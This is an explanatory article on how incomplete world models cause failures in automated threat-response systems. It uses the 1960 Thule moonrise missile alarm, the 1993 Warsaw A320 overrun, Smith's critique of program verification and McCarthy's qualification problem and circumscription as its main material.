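# Incomplete world models in automated systems that respond to threats

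## How automated threat response works, and the moonrise alarm of 1960

An automated threat response system uses sensor data to judge whether a threat exists and, if there is one, starts or recommends a response. Examples include missile warning networks, air defences, stall protection in airliners, automatic emergency brakes in newer cars, and earthquake alerts that slow trains before the strongest shaking arrives. Engineers build these systems for dangers that leave people too little time to assess them, or whose first signs people can't sense.

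Automated threat response systems act on descriptions of their surroundings that always leave some facts out. Most omissions never matter, but occasionally the right response depends on a missing fact. Equipment that is working perfectly can then brake a car for a shadow on the road or warn of an attack that isn't happening. In the best-known case, on 5 October 1960, the rising Moon set off the highest alarm level of the newest American missile warning radar.

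### From signal to response

Automated threat response follows much the same steps whatever the threat, and the radar in the 1960 alarm illustrates them well. The radar, part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), stood near Thule in north-west Greenland. Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* describes its design from the perspective of Lincoln Laboratory, the Massachusetts research centre that recommended its basic layout.

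The chain begins when the antenna sends out pulses of radio energy and receives a *signal*, a faint fluctuating current in which echoes mix with noise. *Detection* means picking out the moments when the returning energy is far enough above the noise to count as an object. At Thule, a bank of filters also sorted the echoes by Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion toward or away from the antenna, so each detection included a speed as well as a direction and a distance. The computer then joins successive detections into a *track*, the path of one supposed object. *Classification* compares the track with the kinds of object the designers provided for, such as missiles and satellites.

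The next step is a *threshold*, the amount of evidence that the designers have chosen as enough. The system raises an *alarm* when the evidence crosses it. BMEWS graded its alarms, and in 1960 the highest level was five. The last step is the *response*. For BMEWS, this mainly involved the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which could take off before warheads reached their bases. SAC could call the bombers back, which is impossible with launch on warning, the firing of nuclear missiles on a sensor report before any warhead has landed. Each step passes on less information than it received, so an officer who looks at an alarm level sees a single digit and not the radar echoes that produced it.

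A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve its response, while a system with a human on the loop responds by itself as a person watches and can stop it, as a driver can override an emergency brake. BMEWS had people in the loop. According to Stone and Banner, command centre staff had to validate an alert in a direct telephone call with the radar site before it could go to the President or the bomber force.

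A system's world model is the set of objects, properties and rules it uses to describe its surroundings, whether engineers wrote them down or a program learned them from data. A household smoke alarm has about the smallest world model possible: one property, the density of particles in a small chamber, and one rule, which sounds the horn above a set density. If somebody is frying bacon, that fact is situational context, meaning that it bears on whether an alarm is true but is not among the system's inputs. If the bacon sets off the horn, the result is a false alarm, a warning given when there is no threat. If a fire smoulders behind a closed door and no smoke reaches the chamber, the system fails to warn of a real threat, which is called a miss. The maker can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but at any setting the alarm still has no input that shows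 whether somebody is cooking.

### The new radar in Greenland

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and within weeks the US Air Force had drawn up a requirement for a chain of radars across the far north. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a formerly secret study for the Air Defense Command, a missile from the Soviet Union would take 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States. Radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain could detect it early enough to give bombers and fighters at least 15 minutes to take off and scatter. The requirement called for the network to be fully reliable in all weather and to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary does not list the Moon as a possible source of false alarms.

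Thule, the first site, had four fixed antennas by August 1960. Each was 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, and together they covered an arc of 160 degrees over northern Europe and north central Asia. Each antenna cast two thin, fan-shaped beams that swept from side to side, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper one. The computer could use the missile's position, speed and course to estimate its trajectory, and then its point of impact to within a radius of 300 miles.

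The radars could also miss a missile that flew low enough to pass beneath their fans. Ray records that engineers bent the beams of one Alaskan antenna downward because neither Thule nor Alaska would otherwise have detected low-angle launches from a certain area.

The original design also included a tracking radar, a steerable dish that would follow whatever the fans had detected. Ray says it was meant to reduce false alarms and supply data for impact predictions. But the Defense Department had capped spending, and the dishes were postponed to a later phase. Builders began Thule's one tracker in October 1960 and finished it in July 1961. The site began operating on 1 October 1960, according to Ray, or on 30 September, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Institute for Defense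 Analyses. It therefore started without the radar meant to check its detections. Its staff still had calibration and testing to do, and the site did not qualify for automatic operation until the end of January 1961.

### The alarm of 5 October

A few days after the start, the Moon rose within the arc the antennas covered. The transmitters were powerful enough and the receivers sensitive enough to pick up its echo from 384,400 kilometres away. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had managed the project, puts the round trip at 2.6 seconds and describes the echoes as looking exactly like those of much nearer missiles.

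The likeness arises because a radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo. BMEWS had to detect missiles up to 4,800 kilometres away, and an echo from that range takes about a thirtieth of a second. A radar that waited only that long between pulses would send about eighty more before the first one's echo returned from the Moon. If nothing in the echo marks it as old, the computer pairs it with the latest pulse and calculates a distance of a few thousand kilometres or less. The calculation assumes that every echo belongs to the most recent pulse, which is true for missiles within range.

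The alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado Springs, went to level five. According to Ray, the system reported a penetration of the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, of the upper fan as the Moon climbed. An attack should have produced impact predictions, but none followed, so the NORAD staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues give the same account and add that SAC also judged the alarm false.

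That reason came from the system's own output, but another reason nobody retaliated came from outside it. An essay against civil defence in the Hungarian-American weekly Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961) gave this second reason thirteen months later. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, was in charge that day, and he asked one of the American officers where Khrushchev was. "In New York City," the officer answered. The Soviet premier had come for the United Nations General Assembly. A Soviet attack on the United States that day would have left him in enemy territory, and quite possibly under Soviet warheads.

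Khrushchev's whereabouts made an attack much less believable, though they did not prove that the echoes were harmless. The same echoes were therefore less likely to mean an attack. Had he been in a blast shelter, the essayist noted, an attack would have been more credible and the ambiguous data would have "added up differently". BMEWS measured directions, distances and speeds, so even a better antenna could not have located a head of government. Anyone with a newspaper could have supplied that fact, but the system's world model had no place for it. It entered the decision because a man thought to ask where Khrushchev was.

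The repair took some months. RCA, the main contractor, proposed a test based on perigee, the point of an orbit closest to the Earth. Stone and Banner report that this test removed most of the Moon alarms but not all. A Lincoln Laboratory team travelled to Thule in December 1960, and one of its members thought of a simpler solution, changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. The receiver would have moved to another frequency by the time an echo came back from the Moon, but a missile's echo would return long before the change. The commander of NORAD heard the proposal on 20 January 1961, and the Moon caused no further problems.

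Ray lists other causes of alarms. The first was electrical interference from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators used in maintenance. Later, the growing number of satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans until a modification in July 1961. Each time, engineers learned from an alarm that there was something the system didn't account for, and then changed the system to account for it.

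### How far the accounts agree

Accounts of the episode differ on the number of missiles. Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962), published in the Washington Star eighteen months after the event, says BMEWS signalled one. Time, reviewing a television re-enactment, described more than a hundred objects moving across the pole. Among later versions, Gulf News's *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* has dozens of missiles and Commonplace Facts (2025) has nearly a thousand. The declassified histories by Ray and by Wainstein and colleagues give no number, so they cannot settle the matter. The figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a beam that sweeps back and forth every few seconds hits the Moon repeatedly, and a writer could count that as one report or hundreds.

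Many computer scientists know the version in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), in which the system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, repeats the figure, but it appears in neither of the declassified histories. Ray gives a figure of 99 percent for the share of a missile raid that a site with both kinds of radar could expect to detect. Such a figure measures how rarely the network would miss missiles, which does not establish how likely an alarm is to be real. The 99.9 percent may have begun as someone's interpretation of level five, or it may come from an unpublished document. Until a source is found, the evidence supports saying only that the system reported "the highest alarm level."

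Borning also wrote that nobody had thought about the Moon when specifying how the system should act. That fits everything in Ray, but it would go too far to conclude that nobody knew radar could detect the Moon, since Lincoln Laboratory's development radar for BMEWS, at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts, also did pioneering work in detecting the Moon and planets.

Accounts of the reaction range from calm checking to near panic, as Wright remarks. Time's profile of Holmes describes a "frantic flap" across the continent and bombers poised on the runways. A popular book quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* goes further, describing aircraft scrambled and missiles fuelled. The same passage calls the Greenland radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska, and this error casts doubt on its other claims. According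 to Radomes' *BMEWS*, a technician's memoir of his service at Thule, the doors of Cheyenne Mountain were shut and locked for several hours, but NORAD was not yet using the mountain. Ray places its operations centre at the time in a windowless three-storey building at an air base in Colorado, and Wainstein and colleagues date the completion of the hardened successor to 1963 at the earliest.

The two declassified studies deserve the most weight, because Ray worked from the contractor's final report and the command's half-yearly histories, and both studies went to readers with security clearances, who did not need to be reassured or entertained. But they are still the defence establishment's account of its own conduct, and they do not describe what the bomber crews did in the minutes before SAC reached a decision. Both are compatible with some precautionary movement on the airfields. Fryklund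 wrote that SAC responded quickly and stopped well short of war.

The two studies also differ in some details. Wainstein and colleagues report echoes in one of the fans, while Ray reports them in both. If only one fan picked up echoes, that would easily explain why the computer predicted no impacts, because it would have had only half the data it needed. Ray's interval of 20 minutes is also hard to reconcile with the Moon's motion. At Thule's latitude the Moon rises at most about 3.5 degrees an hour, so it should have taken at least an hour to climb from one fan to the other, unless the lower fan detected it late. Either interval is far too long for a missile whose whole flight lasts at most 46 minutes.

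It also remains unclear who recognised the Moon. According to Time's profile, Holmes was woken in New Jersey and worked it out from a description over the telephone. Stone and Banner credit an Air Force captain at the site, who suspected a malfunction, switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and noticed that the echoes stopped. As they describe it, the test could not have been enough, because echoes from missiles would have stopped too. The captain could have identified the Moon by the delay, since its echoes would have kept arriving for more than two seconds after the transmitter was switched off and a missile's for only a small fraction of a second, but Stone and Banner do not mention that he timed them. They also date the alarm to 6 September, before the site had begun regular work, while Ray, Wainstein and colleagues, and the weekly of 1961 all give 5 October.

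The technician's memoir casts doubt on the explanation that the computer mistook the Moon for missiles. He writes that the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts did not fit the program's criteria for a real threat, and that the alarm came because the volume of returns overwhelmed the computer. He was probably repeating what colleagues told him, since he had come to Thule with the crew for the later tracking radar, and Time's description of the echoes suggests that the computer did mistake them for missiles. The declassified histories do not show which account is correct, but in both accounts every component was working.

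Slemon's question is the least well supported of the well-known details. Neither declassified history mentions it, and Commonplace Facts names a different officer, Colonel Robert Gould, as acting commander. But the better sources don't contradict the exchange, and it appeared in print while Slemon was still serving. Nobody can now say how much it mattered compared with the missing impact predictions.

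### Broken parts and wrong descriptions

Fryklund's article was mainly about another alarm. At the height of the Berlin crisis in late 1961, lights at SAC headquarters in Nebraska indicated a problem with BMEWS, and when officers tried to reach Colorado Springs, they found the lines dead. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered the alert bombers to the runways. The connections came back after about four minutes. Investigators found that several lines meant to back one another up ran together at the point where the trouble had occurred. Borning traces the NORAD alarms of June 1980 to a failed chip that put random digits into a message. In both cases, equipment had failed, and engineers could find and repair the fault.

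The transmitters, receivers and computer at Thule worked as designed, but the alarm was still false. For this reason, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith later used the case in an argument about the limits of proving programs correct. A system can misrepresent the world even when no part is broken, and an inspection that compares the equipment with its design will then find no fault.

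## What a proof of correctness leaves out

Program verification is a branch of computer science whose practitioners prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. By the summer of 1985, the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it. That summer, Smith presented *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) at a symposium on accidental nuclear war, part of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War's congress in Budapest. He asked whether people could feel safer if every program in a launch-on-warning system came with such a proof. He answered no, and his reasons apply to automated response systems of every kind.

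### From representation to action

The argument starts from the premise that a computer manipulates representations, which are formulas and data inside the machine that stand for things outside it. A program that administers a drug, for example, contains a description of the patient. A toaster contains no description of bread, although its designer has some idea of what bread is like.

Any such description depends on a model. Before writing the drug program, somebody must decide which properties of a patient matter, perhaps weight, age and sex, and how they determine the rate at which the body absorbs the drug. Traffic lights also depend on a model, in which everything waiting contains about as much metal as a car and crosses the junction at a certain speed. Bicycles often fail to trigger the metal detectors under the road, and Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the cross traffic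 got its green light.

A usable model has to leave things out. The drug model omits the patient's taste in music, and a hospital blueprint omits the proteins in the timber. Smith considers such omissions necessary because a description that included everything would be as unmanageable as the world itself. People think with partial models for the same reason.

However, the program acts in the real world, including the parts its model omits. The patient who receives the drug may have an allergy that nobody recorded, and the result can depend on it. A proof can't take the allergy into account, because the program and the specification both describe the patient in the model's terms. Smith concludes that no proof about a program can guarantee the right action, although a proven program may still do the right thing every day for decades.

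Smith drew the program, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Logicians have a precise theory of the link between program and model, called model theory, and program verification grew out of it. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the link between model and world, and that it was unclear whether a formal one was possible. He placed the Thule alarm in this second link, because the model was too simple, although the program did not fail in the model's terms.

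### A proven program that returns 1 and 14

One of Smith's examples needs only school arithmetic. Suppose someone wants a program that splits a number into two factors, and writes this specification:

Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

The specification describes the answer but not how to find it. The programmer then writes a procedure that tries pairs of numbers until the product is C, and correctly proves that any pair it returns satisfies the specification. When C is 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows.

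The programmer expected 2 and 7, but 1 and 14 also satisfy the specification, as 1 and C do for any number C. The specification needs to exclude 1 as a factor, which also excludes C, since the other factor would then be 1. Even with that condition, the program could return −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 rules out negative numbers, but then 13 and every other prime have no answer, and the specification needs another clause to cover them.

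All these mistakes are in the specification, which is the standard the program is checked against. A proof establishes only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible, so Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with *relative consistency*. Borning also prefers this term. When a proof fails, programmers have no particular reason to trust the specification over the program, and they usually adjust both until the two are consistent. Smith still thought it useful to attempt a proof, because doing so forces people to spell out their model, and they often find simple errors along the way.

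Factoring is an easy case, because anyone who tries the program on 14 sees the mistake, and arithmetic does not depend on its surroundings. Smith also imagined a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flung projectiles whenever the door opened. But a perfectly good refrigerator would break the contract as soon as its owner unplugged it or ran a toaster inside it. People who read contracts fill these gaps with common sense. Without it, the contract would also have to describe the owner and the electricity supply.

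### Writing the assumptions down

Software engineers have a notation for the part that the refrigerator contract leaves unsaid. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates what the customer wants from what the machine must do. The requirement, R, is a condition in the world that the customer wants to be true. The specification, S, covers only the signals that pass between the machine and its surroundings. To connect them, the engineer needs domain assumptions, K, which are claims about the world that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson himself writes E, for environment.) The design is sound if

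K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from the statements on its left, without any further facts about the world. In their course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call the formula the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, after Jackson and his collaborator Pamela Zave. Zave, summarizing her work with Jackson, writes that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

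Jackson's main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the machine has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson relates the sensor and motor to the car's position by assuming that the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the program switches off the motor when the sensor comes on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below floor level.

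Now suppose the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches. The program still meets S, and a proof of this is still valid, but the car stops 3.75 inches too high because K is now false.

Jackson also gives a requirement that no program could satisfy with ordinary lift equipment. If a passenger asks for the tenth floor and gets out at the fourth, the customer wants the lift to cancel the request. The buttons and sensors don't identify passengers, so a program can't work out who has left. BMEWS likewise received no information about where Khrushchev was. More careful programming could not have helped in either case without a new source of information.

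### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, killing one of the pilots and a passenger. The landing is a good test of the formula because the aircraft was in working order and its logic worked as designed.

An A320 has three ways to slow down after touchdown. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers could be disastrous in flight, so the aircraft's logic keeps them locked until the aircraft is on the ground. In Jackson's terms, R was roughly that these devices should work on the runway and never in the air.

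No sensor directly detects that an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers relied on indirect signs. The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers would extend under the same condition, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. A separate rule for the wheel brakes also depended on wheel speed. The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers. For S to ensure R, K had to include the claim that an aircraft on the runway promptly compresses both shock absorbers or spins the wheels on both legs.

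A weather front was crossing the airport as the A320 approached, and pilots who landed earlier had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind. The crew flew about 20 knots faster than usual, the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed for wind shear. Airbus's manual allowed 15. They banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, but by then the wind was mostly behind them. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, and the limit was 10. The flight recorder recorded the following sequence on the 2,800-metre runway.

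| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the runway | Speed over the ground | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right leg compresses |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew has selected full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left leg compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

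The wheel brakes began to work about 13 seconds after first contact. During the first nine seconds, the aircraft used more than a quarter of the runway with its spoilers and reversers locked. The crew believed they had landed, and in the ordinary sense they had. The left wheels may even have been touching the wet runway for part of that time, since the recorded touchdown depended on the landing gear leg being compressed.

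The delay occurred because the wings were still carrying most of the weight. Compressing both legs required a load of at least 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes, divided almost evenly between them. The spoilers remove lift and put weight on the wheels, but they stayed locked until enough weight was already there. Wheel speed was also supposed to unlock them, but it did not do so in time either.

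Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that much of the online debate about such accidents lacked the numbers needed to judge which effects mattered. He had worked on the A320's landing gear as a chief engineer at British Aerospace. Ladkin (1996), in *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control*, summarises Leyman's findings that lift made it impossible to compress the switches at the speeds flown, and that the aircraft would probably have left the runway even without aquaplaning, in which tyres lose their grip on a film of water.

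A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft might have overrun the runway even if its braking devices had not been locked, though much more slowly. Once the devices were working, the aircraft slowed by about 2 metres per second every second. At that rate, it would have needed some 1,900 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 metres left. Braking from first contact might therefore just have been enough, but the devices take a few seconds to deploy, and the aircraft would have used up the margin in that time.

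Specialists disagreed over what kind of failure this was. Ladkin, a computer scientist and pilot, suggested soon after the accident that the fault might lie in the requirements. The official finding, which Ladkin quotes, put the crew's decisions first and listed the braking logic and the manual's poor information on landing distances as influences on what they did. Leyman objected to calling all unwelcome behaviour a design fault, since engineers can't make an aircraft tolerate every departure from its limits.

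In terms of the formula, the dispute is over who was responsible for keeping K true. The assumption about both legs was reasonable for landings at normal speed within the tailwind limit, so one view is that the crew took the aircraft outside those conditions. Another is that K was too narrow, because a braking system should allow for a fast, slightly banked landing on a wet runway. The airline's own manual gives the second view some support, since it permitted the extra speed. On either view the logic satisfied S, and proving that it did would not have made the aircraft stop sooner.

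### Why simulation does not fill the gap

Smith points out that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for a long time in the place where they use it, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. Where such experience is impossible, engineers usually substitute simulation. Smith objects that a simulation tests only the link between the program and the model, because its builders make the artificial world out of the objects and rules they already have in mind. If the designers of a simulated Arctic sky have thought only of missiles, satellites and meteors, the simulation will not include the Moon.

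Borning reaches the same conclusion from engineering practice. Designers test for the circumstances they anticipate, but the worst problems come from ones they didn't foresee. A simulation caused a false alert at NORAD on 9 November 1979, when human error put a test tape of a simulated attack into the live warning system. The simulated missiles fitted the system's world model well enough to be taken for real ones, and ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert that followed.

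Real-world testing does expose bad models, often quickly. Borning makes this point about the moonrise incident, which happened when Thule had been operating for only a few days. He also mentions Gemini V, a crewed American spacecraft. A programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the Sun, and a single flight revealed the omission when the spacecraft came down 100 miles from its intended landing point.

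A nuclear warning system, however, must also work during a crisis, when forces on both sides are on high alert and officers are less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error. As far as Borning could establish from public sources, the American and Soviet command systems had never operated with both sides on high alert. The highest American conference for assessing an attack had never met. Engineers could gain experience of those conditions only through a series of crises, each carrying the danger that the system is supposed to reduce.

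Engineers would need to observe about 300 crises without an error to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that a system responds wrongly in fewer than one crisis in a hundred. If the error rate were exactly one in a hundred, the chance of getting through n crises without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent when n is 299. This calculation assumes that each crisis resembles the next and that nobody changes the system in the meantime. Borning expected frequent changes as each side introduced new weapons.

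Calculating the probability of an accident does not solve the problem, because the calculation covers only the kinds of accident that somebody has already thought of. The physicist Richard Garwin, who advocated a limited capacity to launch missiles under attack, estimated the risk that random noise would reproduce a secret launch code. He found that even with a thousand candidate signals a minute, the danger would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the calculation in a narrow sense but calls it most misleading, because it covers one route to an accidental launch and ignores the many others.

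### How far the argument reaches

Repairing a model after it fails works best when the system's errors are frequent and survivable. Engineers at Thule added the Moon once they knew about it, and the same process of failure and repair has made lifts and airliners very safe. Smith accepts that people learn from action how good their models are, but adds that they need "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". The owner of a household smoke alarm has that luxury, and learns within a week that cooking bacon can set it off. Serious errors are infrequent in a system that launches missiles on warning, and nobody can count on being able to repair it after the first one.

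Smith fully accepted that people also rely on partial models, which may make it seem unfair to fault machines for doing so. He thought that a person with a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike would be in no better position than a computer, so he suggested slowing the weapons down. But he noticed that nobody expects people to be correct in the way a program is supposed to be. Armies and courts assume that instructions are incomplete, so a court-martial can punish a soldier for following an order blindly.

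The most thorough criticism is Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He denies that leaving things out must distort what remains. If he says that his jacket is red and does not mention its size or buttons, the statement is still exactly true. He adds that if programmers had access to the world only through models, they would have nothing to compare the models with and could never tell a good one from a bad one. He concludes that they must sometimes be able to describe the relevant feature of the world directly. He argues that for some programs, mainly those that do mathematical calculations, the requirement itself can be known to be right, and a proof then establishes everything one could want except that the hardware works.

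Ladkin is right that Smith's claim is too sweeping if it covers all programs. Smith partly concedes this when he describes the link between model and world as relatively unproblematic in mathematics. He also allows that modelling works best in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called systematic domains, such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and relations are clearly defined in advance. But the remark about the jacket does not help a system that has to act. "There is an echo with this delay" may be exactly true, but concluding that a missile is coming also requires that nothing else could have produced the echo. If the model omits another possible cause, that assumption is false. Ladkin himself lists missile early warning among the systems for which nobody can establish precisely whether the requirements match what the users intend.

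Ladkin and Smith also use the word "correct" differently. Ladkin says he would certainly sleep better if all these systems were proven correct, because he defines a correct system as one that does the right thing. Smith was writing about what verifiers prove, which is that a system agrees with its specification. On that narrower question, Ladkin says almost everyone in software engineering, including the verifiers, already accepted Smith's point.

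One of Smith's objections to verification concerned the size of the programs it could handle, and that limit has since risen. In 1985 the method could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, while the planned American missile defence needed an estimated ten million. Ladkin saw no reason in principle why larger programs could not be verified. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Such a proof rules out whole classes of programming error that testing might never find. The team stated its assumptions, including that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later proofs no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.

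Ladkin describes a simple way to build such assumptions into the specification. The engineer claims that either the hardware has failed or the system does P, rather than simply that the system does P. If the system then doesn't do P, it follows from the proof that the hardware has failed. The engineer can treat operators the same way, by claiming that the system will behave as specified if they do what the manual requires. For an A320, the condition would include speed and tailwind. Stating the condition makes the proof's dependence on the pilots explicit and shows the airline what they must do, but it doesn't ensure that they do it.

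A known assumption can still fail if nobody ensures that it stays true. On 19 January 1995 an X-31A research aircraft crashed in California after ice blocked the tube that supplied air pressure readings to its flight control computer. Ladkin reports that the engineers had deliberately left the tube unheated and had not adapted the control system to cope with ice. The design was sound only as long as the aircraft avoided icing conditions. One participant in the debate suggested that the pilot had not been told that the heating was disconnected.

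Someone at the X-31 project had considered ice, but engineers may miss other assumptions entirely, and they can state, monitor or train for an assumption only after recognising it as one. Jackson warns that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Completing K is therefore a different kind of task from proving that a program meets S, and it faces what philosophers and AI researchers call the qualification problem.

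## Why the relevant facts cannot all be listed in advance

People who call a world model incomplete may mean any of three things. The world may contain too many facts to store. The facts may be storable, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. Or the designers may never have thought of a fact, so the system has no terms for recording it.

Deciding in advance which facts will matter is harder than storing them, and more memory does not help with it. A computer could easily hold the travel plans of every head of government. But to use them in 1960, the warning system would also have needed a rule connecting Khrushchev's visit to New York with the meaning of radar echoes, and somebody would have had to think of that rule before the alarm. The engineers also failed to select a relevant fact when they left out the Moon, since Lincoln Laboratory already knew that radar could detect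 it.

In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini illustrate a failure of conception with the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. The possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her, so she could not have found it by searching through everything she knew. Similarly, a computer cannot find something its designers left out by searching the information it has, even if the designers knew about it themselves.

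### A rule that always needs another condition

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, named the qualification problem. In 1960 he proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and act when it could deduce that it should. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrates the problem with this approach using a rule about crossing a river by rowboat, which works only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Each added condition makes the rule safer but harder to use, because the program must establish all of them before it can conclude anything. Yet anyone who reads the list can still think of another requirement. McCarthy doesn't prove that the list is infinite, but a rule is unsafe as long as one condition that matters is missing, and nobody has a test that shows when the list is complete.

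McCarthy illustrates the point with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The bridge would add an option and the leak would ruin a plan, but both are consistent with every sentence of the puzzle, so logic alone cannot exclude them.

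The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns the effects of an action, whereas the qualification problem concerns its preconditions. A program that plans ahead must work out what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Rowing across a river doesn't change the number of missionaries or the capacity of the boat, though this isn't stated in the puzzle. Likewise, launching an interceptor doesn't change the identity of any other aircraft. A program with 50 actions and 200 properties might need up to 10,000 such statements. The number is finite because the program's vocabulary determines it, and logicians can replace most of the statements with a general rule that a property persists unless a listed action changes it. A missing precondition can involve something outside the vocabulary, so engineers can't count the missing preconditions in the same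 way.

Philosophers often use "frame problem" more broadly, to mean the question of how any reasoner finds the relevant facts among everything it knows.

### How an unrecorded airliner becomes hostile

Many programs avoid long lists of exceptions by making the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything not recorded as true counts as false. A traveller who sees no nine o'clock flight to Oslo on an airport's departure board makes the same assumption, and is nearly always right, because the airport lists every departure. Now consider a small air-defence program with this rule:

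An aircraft is hostile if it is approaching, it is not a friendly military aircraft, and it is not a civil flight.

The program has a radar, a list of friendly military aircraft and a file of civil flight plans. Suppose an airliner takes off late and its revised plan has not reached the file. The radar shows that it is approaching. The program finds no entry for it in the military list and concludes that it is not friendly. It finds no entry in the flight plans either and concludes that it is not civil. All the conditions of the rule hold, so the program classifies the airliner as hostile. Every record it consulted was true, but it treated the lack of a record of a civil flight as proof that the flight was not civil.

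If the engineers dropped the closed-world assumption, a missing record would leave the aircraft's status unknown. The program then couldn't classify an aircraft as hostile until somebody recorded that it was not civil, and attackers don't supply such records. The system would avoid a false alarm but repeatedly miss real attacks. It needs to be able to presume that an aircraft is hostile and withdraw that presumption if new information contradicts it.

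Ordinary logic does not allow this, because it is *monotonic*: if a conclusion follows from a set of facts, it also follows from any larger set that includes them. Late news about a flight plan could not cancel the conclusion that the airliner was hostile. McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, is a form of default reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion unless it has information to the contrary. The engineers first rewrite the rule:

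An approaching aircraft with no military or civil record is hostile, unless something prevents its identification.

The program then assumes that nothing prevents identification except what its facts require. Let P be the property of preventing identification, and let A(P) be the stored facts about that property. For any other property Φ that the program can express, circumscription adds:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

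In words, if a property Φ covers no more things than P and also fits the facts, then P covers no more things than Φ. Suppose the stored facts include no obstacle to identification. A property that applies to nothing then fits them, so the program concludes that nothing prevents identification and that the aircraft is hostile. If a technician adds the fact that the flight-plan link is preventing identification, a property that applies to nothing no longer fits, so the program can no longer conclude that the aircraft is hostile.

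Rules in this form are also easier to correct. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) uses the title phrase to mean how easily people can modify a set of facts to account for new phenomena. Engineers can add a newly discovered obstacle to the air-defence program as one more sentence, without rewriting the rule for hostile aircraft.

The rewritten rule still works only if someone reports that the link has failed and someone has already told the program that a failed link prevents identification. The engineers also have to choose the default, which is not a question of logic. Circumscription would work equally well with a rule that an unrecorded aircraft is civil unless something shows that it is hostile. The choice depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a miss.

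Circumscription can also produce mistaken conclusions. McCarthy shows that if a program is told only that A or B is a block, it will conclude by circumscription that exactly one of them is. By the same reasoning, a program told only that the radio or the transponder receiver has failed will conclude that one of them still works, even though the facts don't rule out a fire that destroyed both.

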